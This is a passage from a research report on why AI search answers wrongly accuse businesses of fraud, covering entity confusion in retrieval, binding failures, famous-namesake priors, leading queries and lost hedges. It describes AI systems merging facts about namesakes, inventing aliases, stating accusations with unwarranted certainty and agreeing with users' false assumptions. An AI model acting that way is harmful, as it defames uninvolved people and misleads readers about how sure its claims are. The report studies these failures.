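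*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer said "the country" instead of "the Philippines", so it ranked too low to be retrieved. An automatic classifier attributed 207 of the 832 wrong answers in one test to splitting the text in places that separated a reference like this from the name it stood for. The classifier agreed with human judgements of the error type only about 40% of the time, so the figure is rough. The number of such errors fell to 78 after the researchers split the text at sentence boundaries and retrieved more passages.

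In that example, losing the name kept the system from finding the right passage. As legal collections show, it can also lead the system to retrieve the wrong one. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, found that over 95% of the passages retrieved from a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements came from a document other than the one containing the answer.

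When asked whether an agreement with a company called Evelozcity allowed the other party to develop similar information independently, the system returned the heading of an agreement with ROI Corporation. Non-disclosure agreements consist mostly of standard clauses, and the names and dates that distinguish them may appear only at the beginning. Once the system splits the agreements into passages, a clause from one looks much like the same clause from any other.

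The researchers then had a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters and added the summary to the start of every passage from that document. For Evelozcity, the summary named the company and the purpose of the agreement, and the system found the right clause. Across four legal collections, the change roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document. Nothing else changed, so this is good evidence that missing context had caused many of the errors. *StrucChunk* (2026) gives a similar explanation and adds the headings above each provision to its passages.

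Most web pages are less uniform than non-disclosure agreements, so the 95% figure can't be applied to ordinary search. But consumer warnings about subscription traps or rogue traders do resemble one another, because they list the same complaints and give the same advice to object in writing.

### Rewritten queries and merged records

A system that rewrites the user's question could drop the detail that separates two namesakes, such as "Leeds", or add a word that attracts accusations, such as "complaints". The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers mostly treat rewriting as an improvement, and Leung and colleagues recommend it for finding pages that use different words from the user's. But in Ning and colleagues' results, the three extra words raised BM25's accuracy from 30.8% to 70.6% when it had to choose among papers with the same name. A rewrite that removed such words would presumably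 undo much of that gain. In the Munich case, the query already contained the accusation "Betrugsmasche", so no rewriting was needed to introduce it.

Search companies also keep databases of entities, such as Google's Knowledge Graph, which supplies the fact boxes beside some search results. If a database has merged two people's records, a system that looks up the right entry could still receive facts about the wrong person.

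Software that joins records by name risks such mergers. *HELEA* (2026) tested methods for matching records between public databases such as DBpedia and Wikidata. On two of the usual tests, comparing names found the right match for 82.5% and 99.9% of records. On new tests made up of records with the same name, it judged only 41% and 46% of pairs correctly, about the same as calling every pair a match.

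Language models do no better when given only a name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test based on historical records of the Mongol world, included five pairs of different people with identical names. All five models scored zero on these pairs when they were given only the names. Telling such people apart requires other evidence, such as dates, relatives or political setting.

Giving every person in a database a separate identifier does not prevent the error either. In another part of Amin's study, a language model wrote queries to such a database to find the companies where a person was an officer or director. Some of the queries searched by surname instead of identifier, and so treated three people called Lozano as one. This method produced six false statements in 60 attempts, all from confusing people who shared a surname.

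### What this means for commercial search

The documented cases leave little doubt that commercial search retrieves documents about the wrong company. The reasons can only be inferred, because search providers do not publish how they score passages for AI answers. Their systems probably combine word matching and embeddings with other signals, such as links and the user's location, and may use a second model to reorder the results. The other signals or the reordering could make these errors rarer than in the experiments.

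Researchers have produced the effects of similarity ranking, rare names, famous namesakes and badly split passages in systems they could inspect, so the evidence for these causes is fairly strong. Rewritten queries and merged records could also plausibly cause the error, but the evidence for them is weaker because the experiments come from related problems.

*StrucChunk* cites an earlier study which found that commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers in 17% to 33% of cases, and that retrieval failures caused roughly 40% to 50% of the errors. Those failures can include finding nothing useful, so the figures do not measure how often the tools retrieved a document about the wrong party.

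In the Munich case, the accusation in the query may have helped bring up documents about the wrong entity, along with the similar names and shared trade. Measuring how much each contributed would require Google's ranking scores for that search, which are not public.

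## Why does the model combine facts about different entities?

A model can still answer correctly when its prompt contains passages about two entities, but it has to keep each fact attached to the person or company the passage describes. Researchers call this binding. In the Corvane example, the model must attach the court fine to the Bristol firm, not the one in Leeds.

Current models can mostly keep facts about different entities separate when the entities have different names and the text makes clear which fact belongs to which. This is harder when the entities share a name, or when one has a famous namesake in the model's training data.

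### How a model keeps facts apart

As a language model reads, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. It has no table with a row for each company, so the information connecting the fine with the Bristol firm must be in those numbers.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for this connection using short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model marks the two halves of each pair with matching labels, which they call binding IDs. For an attribute a in pair number k, the activations are roughly a sum:

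activations = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the attribute, such as Thailand, and b(k) is the label for the pair. The activations for Bob's name include a matching label, so the model can find where he lives from the country whose label fits.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the labels on the two countries and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the labels.

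They also moved the two labels closer together. When the labels were nearly the same, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing between two people. Binding can therefore fail if two entities get labels that are too similar. The researchers set these labels by hand, though, so the experiment does not show whether two companies with similar names would get similar labels.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later identified a part of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which entities appear. Changing that part changed which attribute the model gave to which entity.

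In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied longer lists in nine open models and found that the models look up an answer in three ways. Suppose a text says that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, and the question is who loves pie. The model can use position, working out that pie is in the second pair and taking the name from there. It can use the word itself, finding the pair that contains "pie". Or it can follow a direct pointer to "Ann" that it set up earlier in its processing.

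Position worked well at the beginning and end of a list but poorly in the middle. With 20 groups of words, it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's behaviour in the middle, and it often pointed to a neighbouring group instead of the right one. The other two methods usually made up for this. But when the researchers separated the groups with long stretches of filler text, looking up by word became weaker and position became even less precise. A prompt full of web pages probably resembles the text with filler more than a tidy list.

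All the names in these experiments were different. If both firms are called Corvane Roofing, looking up the name finds two matches, and the model needs another word, such as "Bristol", to choose between them. That word may be missing if the system split the article into passages in the wrong place. Shared names should therefore cause more trouble than long lists of different names, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

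### Does the number of entities matter?

Models can also lose track simply because there are too many entities. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested 30 open models. Each prompt contained a list pairing nouns with one-word tasks, then some filler, then a question about which task went with one of the nouns. The paper defined a model's limit as the shortest list at which its recall fell below the midpoint between chance and its score on a single pair.

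The median limit was three pairs for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. In the older Pythia family, the limit stayed between three and six pairs even as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Training to follow instructions made no difference in the one family where the researchers could compare versions with and without it.

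These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, in a related study, *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, answered correctly 98% of the time with eight pairs. The Munich overviews involved at most three companies, so the number of entities alone is unlikely to explain the error.

For *Legible Failures*, researchers also trained a simple classifier to read the correct task from a model's activations. When the models got the pairing wrong, the classifier still found the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a guess among the eight tasks. Shifting the activations towards the classifier's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. This means that in some of the errors, the model had the right connection available but did not use it.

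*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) reports evidence against a simple leak of facts from one passage into the next, at least in the open model Qwen3-32B and with orderly text. The researchers described eight characters in a row and found that each character's trait was still readable in the model's activations for the next character's description. However, the model kept this copy separate from the next character's own trait. When the researchers altered the copy, the model's answer to a question such as who was tall did not change. The model used the copy for other things, such as checking whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

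Binding can still fail because of how a sentence is worded. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by one that swaps their roles and replaces food with drinks. Several large models regularly failed to work out who prepared what, though most were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the newest models, mostly got the difficult version right. Binding has clearly improved, but weaker models could still confuse companies when a web page describes several in one sentence.

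### When the model already knows the name

A model also uses its parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, when it reads the passages. In the simplest case, where one passage contradicts that knowledge, the model usually follows the passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models did so at least 94% of the time. The same paper cites an earlier study in which even an irrelevant passage, such as one about medieval poetry before a question about a film, made models abandon a correct answer from memory in over 60% of cases.

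The model's existing knowledge does not disappear, though. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave models temporary definitions, for example that "doctor" means "forest". In all 11 model settings tested, the word's usual meaning still made associated words such as "hospital" more likely, and the effect was larger when the model ordinarily had a stronger preference for those words. Similarly, a name's association with one famous person might influence answers about someone else with that name.

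Wang and Song (2026) tested almost exactly this in *When the Text Is Silent*, using three recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave them the names of 995 public figures. For comparison, they put other names, including invented ones, into the same texts. The models had to state the person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text, or reply that they could not tell.

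When the text contradicted the famous person's details, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models answered with the famous person's details. The problem arose when the text omitted the requested detail. One text reported only that the person had joined a community choir. With a famous name in that text, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than with an invented name. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Of these unsupported answers, 98.6% were true of the celebrity.

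The other two models did not fill such gaps. But when a job applicant's profile contained little evidence, a famous name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's rating of the applicant's leadership ability by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. It raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.22 points.

This suggests a danger for people who share a name with someone notorious. A page about a dentist is unlikely to mention that he has no criminal record. If the model knows of a fraudster with the same name, it could fill that gap with the fraudster's conviction, and anyone who checked public records would find that the conviction was real. Wang and Song did not ask about crimes, so how often this happens is unknown. They did find that GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of filling gaps rose by 12.4 points when the instructions promised a bonus for specific answers. Designing a search product to favour definite answers might have a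 similar effect.

Adding a sentence saying that the person might share a name with a public figure, but was not that figure, removed the effect. So the model could tell the two people apart, but did not do so by default.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a model's activations that signal whether it recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. By strengthening or weakening these signals, they could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent facts about ones it did not. If a famous name triggers the "known" signal, the model may supply facts about the famous person even though the passage is about someone else. This explanation, which connects the two studies, is plausible but untested.

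### Tests with passages about namesakes

Two 2024 studies tested the whole task by giving models passages about several people or things with the same name. Neither covers a current model, but they show what kinds of answer to expect.

The first is *AmbigDocs*, a set of 36,098 questions by Lee, Ye and Choi (2024). They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list subjects that share a name, and split the articles on those subjects into 100-word passages. For each name, they picked two passages, each about a different subject, that shared a phrase of four to nine words, so that the topics would be similar. A language model then wrote a question that the two passages answered differently, such as "What is the primary use of Lake Whitney?" One Lake Whitney, in Connecticut, is a water source, and another, in Texas, is used for flood control.

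Automatic checks removed unambiguous questions and questions whose answers the passages did not support. A further step looked for answers about other subjects with the same name, which brought the average to 2.92 answers per question. When the researchers checked 100 examples by hand, 4% had a wrong answer and 2% had a passage that discussed more than one namesake.

They sorted the models' replies into five classes. In one example, three judges called Day were born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio:

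- A complete answer gives each judge's full name and state of birth.
- A partial answer does this for only some of them.
- An ambiguous answer gives one state without making clear which judge it means, as in "Judge Day was born in Ohio".
- A merged answer gives several states as if there were only one judge.
- The remaining class is for replies that give no answer.

The results below are for models that received only relevant passages, with no worked examples in the prompt.

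| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 3.1% |

GPT-4 gave the most complete answers, but it combined facts about different entities with the same name about as often as the much smaller models did. The models could understand the passages individually. When they were given one passage at a time, their replies contained on average 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 39% to 63% when they were given all the passages together.

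Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's share of complete answers to 58.6% and cut merged answers to 12.8%. Part of the problem was therefore that the model did not treat distinguishing entities with the same name as part of its task.

Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most problematic and suggest that an ambiguous answer can be useful if it concerns the person the user most likely means. For accusations, ambiguous answers seem just as dangerous as merged ones. "Corvane Roofing was fined for taking deposits" doesn't combine facts about different firms, but a homeowner in Leeds would assume it meant the local firm of that name.

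The second study, *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024), uses a test called WhoQA, which has 5,152 questions about namesakes. Each question has two to eight different answers. The questions cover 13 kinds of fact, such as occupation or date of birth, and two people checked that the passages supported the answers. A response counted as correct only if it gave the answers for all the namesakes.

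With one passage at a time, the 11 models got 92% to 98% right. When they received all the passages together, GPT-3.5 fell from 97.9% to 36.0% and Qwen1.5 14B from 95.5% to 9.9%. Llama 3 70B did best, at 83.8%. Warning the models about the conflict and showing them examples helped most of them, raising GPT-3.5 to 58.9%.

In one example, the passages described a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist, all called George Washington, and the model answered only about the president. That is unhelpful to someone asking about the inventor, but the same error becomes defamatory if the best-known person with a name is a criminal.

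Six of the 11 models did better when there were more than four different answers than when there were four or fewer. Pham and colleagues conclude that models are less sensitive to small conflicts than to large ones. The evidence is not strong, since four models showed the opposite pattern. If they are right, a mix-up between only two companies would be among the harder ones for a model to detect.

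WhoQA does not measure how often models told users that several people shared the name. The closest figures come from questions where a model gave none of the correct answers. The researchers read up to 100 of these per model. GPT-3.5 declined to answer 99% of them, often explaining that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant. Gemma 7B declined 92%, but stated only that it lacked enough information. Qwen1.5 72B declined only 8% and often picked one person without mentioning the others.

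Newer results are mixed. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) uses questions that require several steps of searching and reasoning. GPT-5 found 71% of the correct answers when names were unambiguous and 48% when they were ambiguous. Some of that drop comes from failing to find the right documents, so it overstates how hard it is to tell namesakes apart once their documents are in the prompt.

*When Names Cross Scripts* reports more encouraging results on historical records. When given the surrounding source material, the five models that had failed on names alone separated all five pairs of identically named people, except for one case in which a model declined to decide. The test is small, but together with Wang and Song's results it suggests that current models can usually tell namesakes apart when the text contains enough information. Web passages often lack that information, and a search product that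 must answer within seconds may use a smaller model than the ones researchers test.

### The invented "also known as"

None of the linked pages supported the most puzzling statement in the Munich case, that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" another company. Nobody outside Google has traced the statement's source, so any explanation is a hypothesis.

The model may treat all the retrieved passages as being about a single business. Suppose a user asks about Verlagshaus24, and the system retrieves a warning about a company with a similar name. If the model applies the warning to Verlagshaus24, it has two names for what it treats as one company. It may then write that one is "also known as" the other, because that is a common way to describe a business with two names.

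The assumption would have had some basis. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between ambiguity, where one name can refer to several entities, and variability, where one entity has several names. For example, a New Zealand rugby team appears as both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". The publishers behind Verlagshaus24 also use the name GeraMond. If the prompt also contained the customer reviews complaining about name changes, a third name ending in "24" would have fitted the pattern.

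The same assumption could explain another accusation in the January overviews, that the firm used different names to make itself hard to identify. Someone who read complaints about three companies and believed they were one company would reach that conclusion too.

Models have made comparable errors in tests. AmbigDocs includes a question about when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B gave the dates of the later term "and again" those of the earlier one, as if one man had served both. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), a system that used language models to build a database merged two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga, although one died in 1550 and the other married an emperor in 1622. Both errors involved identical names. In the Munich case the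 names were only similar, so the model would also have had to invent the connection between them.

Google's system may instead have fetched a page that connected the companies, perhaps a forum post by a confused customer, but not linked to it. A database of companies may also have merged their records before the search. The connection could also have come from the model's training, although that seems less likely for a small online shop.

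Google could settle the question if it still has a record of the passages its model received on 26 January. Outsiders could at least test whether the proposed mechanism exists by giving a model accurate pages about two unrelated companies with similar names, asking about one of them, and counting how often the answer includes a made-up alias. Repeating the test with clearly different names, and with and without a real alias in the passages, would show which of these details makes the error more likely.

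## Why does the false answer sound certain?

The first AI Overview about Verlagshaus24 began with "Yes", although none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. Confusing the companies explains the false accusation, but not why the overview stated it so firmly. The likely causes are the wording of the search, the mere presence of fetched text and a training process that rewards guessing. When models rewrite a source, they also tend to drop hedges, which are words such as "may" or "allegedly" that mark a claim as uncertain.

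### Leading questions

The question "Why does company A run a scam?" assumes that it runs one, which linguists call a presupposition. "Is company A a scam?" only suggests it. The Munich search contained only the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche", but the overview answered "Yes", so the system seems to have treated the search as a question about whether the accusation was true.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested how much the strength of an assumption matters. They used five queries for each of roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. The mildest query only asked for information, and the second expressed a tentative belief in the claim. The third took the claim for granted, the fourth requested an article supporting it, and the fifth demanded one.

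The models agreed with false claims more often as the assumption grew stronger. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims overall and 37% to 70% when the assumption was strongest. They were slightly more accurate than the same models without reasoning, but were neutral less often.

The researchers read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty, but most of these still ended with a confident conclusion. A reader who sees only the final answer would not know about the doubt.

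When a model can search, a wrong assumption also affects what it finds. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about fictional people and events and a small collection of documents to search. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess and asked the model to check it. This lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly because they gave wrong answers rather than hedging.

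Both models were much less likely to find the documents that contradicted the guess, and Luna tended to repeat the guessed name in its queries. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened a document with the right answer, but in 45% of those runs it seems to have given the user's wrong answer anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect, so current models differ widely. Xiao and Yu did not test any Google models. Their simple keyword search probably exaggerates the effect of repeating a name.

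Health questions show a similar pattern. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), a wrong assumption in the question often outweighed helpful documents. Neutral questions got better answers, and questions that assumed the right answer got the best ones.

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that explicit instructions to support one side strongly affect answers, while implicit cues affect them much less. A search for a company's name and "scam" contains no explicit instruction. In the Munich case, the word may therefore have done more harm through the pages it brought up than by prompting the model to agree.

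Training models to challenge every assumption would cause other errors. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that systems built to check assumptions also reject true assumptions they cannot prove. Someone asking about a real scam might then read that the scam doesn't exist.

### Passages that do not settle the question

A system that finds nothing conclusive should abstain, which means declining to answer or to make a particular claim. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often models do this. The paper calls the fetched text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

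Text can be relevant to a question without being enough to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what the error means is relevant but does not name the laboratory. Similarly, the law firm's article in the Munich case was about dubious invoices but did not mention the publishers.

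The definition also covers people who share a name. If the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the passages describe a basketball player from New York and a volleyball player from California, they are sufficient because they distinguish the two Mias. But "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

A report that clearly concerns Corvane Roofing of Bristol is insufficient for answering a question about the Leeds firm. But if the passage has lost the word "Bristol", a sufficiency check could miss the entity confusion, because the passage seems to answer the question.

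The researchers first labelled 115 questions by hand, marking whether the passages supplied with each were sufficient to answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of these labels, so they used it to label three larger sets of questions.

Fetched text made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this is desirable, since a model should answer once it has the information. The results on the 115 hand-labelled questions separate the two situations:

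| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Correct, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 9.6% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 7.7% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% |

When the text was insufficient to answer the question, every model abstained at least half the time. But when they answered, all except GPT-4o were wrong more often than right. The contrast was clearest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made very few errors when the text contained the answer and many when it did not. Only 52 of the questions had insufficient text, so small differences between models mean little. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

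Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the study, also report that Gemma answered incorrectly 10.2% of the time with no fetched text and 66.1% of the time with insufficient text. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second figure covers only the questions for which retrieval fell short, and those may be harder. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text at all makes a model more confident, but they did not test this explanation.

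### Why guessing pays

How readily a model answers also depends on how developers train and grade it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

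Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The average score for answering is then:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining still scores zero, so answering is better only if this expected score is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, and adding pt to each side leaves p > t. The model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

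For t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right that a warning concerns the company in the question. Under ordinary grading, making the accusation earns 0.6 points on average. With the penalty, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so the model should abstain. With a 90% chance of being right, the average is zero, and with a 95% chance it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

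Kalai and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to retrieval-augmented systems. If the search finds nothing conclusive, guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance.

The mathematics is sound, but it does not measure how strongly the incentive it describes affects any product. Developers can reward models in training differently from how benchmarks score them. The formula also treats all errors alike, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A false accusation of fraud does more damage than a wrong birthday, so it would justify a higher threshold than ordinary questions need.

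The argument better explains why a model answers at all than why the answer lacks hedging words such as "may". Human feedback explains the wording more directly. Developers ask people to rate answers, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) cite evidence that these raters find assertive text more believable and prefer answers that match their existing beliefs. The second preference would also make models more likely to agree with a leading question.

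Developers often train a separate reward model to predict such ratings and score the main model's answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the reward model learns the raters' preference for confident answers, so a confident invention can score higher than an honest "I don't know". Wachter and colleagues caution that the strength of these effects needs more research. The raters' preference also doesn't show whether ordinary readers trust confident wording more.

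### Hedges lost in rewriting

Models sometimes state as fact what their source gives only as a possibility. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 sentences from scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The models had to paraphrase the sentences, rewrite the scientific ones as newspaper reports or simplify the medical ones for patients. In one example, a radiology report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, but the paraphrase stated that it was the cause.

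The rewriting changed the level of certainty in 12.5% to 75.3% of sentences, depending on the model and task. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Newspaper style caused the most changes, affecting about 75% of sentences for the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 models tested. These models often switched to phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which dropped the original hedge.

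Claude 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Certainty could build up in a similar way on the web if an AI answer summarises pages that are themselves summaries written by other models.

A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version of each sentence was more certain. Its judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical human judge's did. But the human judges agreed with one another only weakly, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

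The study's sentences came from science and medicine, so it does not show how often models drop "allegedly" from an accusation. Formal hedges may survive better than casual ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used machine summaries of Japanese YouTube transcripts, found that summarising mainly removed conversational hedges. But Sergii Grybniak's lawsuit alleges that AI answers presented a regulator's accusation of fraud as a court's finding.

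Lost hedges cannot fully explain the Munich overviews, because no linked page even tentatively accused the publishers of the other companies' practices. The overviews also contained hedges, but mixed them with confident wording based on the same evidence. The first called the scam both "alleged" and well known, and the second put "indications" immediately after "Yes".

### Does the wording match the model's confidence?

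Hedges are useful only if a model uses them when it is less sure. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence for each hedge the model used.

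Average confidence varied little from one hedge to another, although "possibly" should indicate far less confidence than "almost certainly". Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was only about 8% of the mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5. The same hedge also indicated different levels of confidence on different tasks. Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order, but for many of them this came largely from the difference between using a hedge and using none.

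*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports similar results using a score for how well a model's wording matches its confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested how well models' confidence predicted their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. How confident the models' wording sounded predicted accuracy less well than the internal probabilities of their answers, but better than the percentages they stated when asked. All three measures worked best in English, which matters for a case about German search results.

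In one of their results, training to follow instructions made the models' internal probabilities a less reliable guide to accuracy but made the models' stated confidence, in words or percentages, more reliable. Later training therefore does not always make stated confidence less reliable.

Matching a model's wording to its confidence would help with guesses, but perhaps not with entity confusion. A model that mistakes two companies for one may make the same mistake each time someone asks the question. It would then be highly confident by Liu and Cohan's measure, and wording that matched this confidence would still present the accusation as fact.

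## Does confident wording do more harm than hedged wording?

Confident wording probably does more harm overall, because people are more likely to rely on an AI answer when it sounds certain. But in two small experiments, adding words such as "allegedly" to an accusation barely changed how people judged the accused. Such hedges also don't correct entity confusion, because a statement that a company "may have defrauded customers" is still about the wrong company.

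### From a sentence to a loss

A company loses a customer to a false answer only if the customer sees the answer, takes it seriously, doesn't discover the mistake and decides to go elsewhere. The size of the loss then depends on the business. Wolf River Electric and Ashley MacIsaac each say that a single client cancelled because of a false answer, so a false answer can do serious harm even if very few people see it.

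The wording of an answer can affect whether people believe an accusation, check it and act on it. It doesn't change the value of a lost contract, and it has little effect on who sees the answer, which depends mostly on the search. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 searches in seven countries. Google gave an AI answer to 49% of questions but to only 4% of searches for a particular website, so someone who asks whether a firm is honest is much more likely to get an AI answer than someone looking for the firm's home page.

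Few people check the sources of an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% on pages without one.

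These data don't prove that the summaries caused people to click less. Google showed summaries more often for questions and long searches, and people might click less after those searches anyway. Pew also collected the result pages in April, so the summaries may have differed from those people saw in March. The 1% figure doesn't depend on the comparison, although it counts only the first three sources in each summary. The figures also cover searches of every kind, and people about to spend thousands on solar panels presumably check sources more often than people looking up a film star's age.

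### Why readers miss a swapped company

Even careful readers have trouble telling from the text alone whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people explanations that three older models had written for their answers to exam and trivia questions. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

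The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

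A swapped company is probably even harder to spot than a wrong quiz answer. Suppose a homeowner in Leeds reads that a court fined Corvane Roofing. She sees the right name, a believable offence and a link to a real news report. The only clue to the error is in the linked report, which concerns a firm in Bristol. To catch it, she has to open the report, notice the city and know that the local firm has no branch there.

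Links can make the problem worse. In the main part of their study, Li and Aral showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and adult vaccines, some with links and some without. Links increased both trust in the text and willingness to share it, and broken or invented links had as much effect as valid ones. Participants did show some caution about AI, trusting the same text less when told that AI had written it than when it appeared as ordinary search results.

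In cases of entity confusion, the links usually work and the linked pages are often accurate. A page's title alone may seem to confirm the accusation. In the Munich case, readers had to open the law firm's article to find that it did not mention the publishers.

### Evidence that confident wording increases reliance

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. The following are some of the results:

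| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

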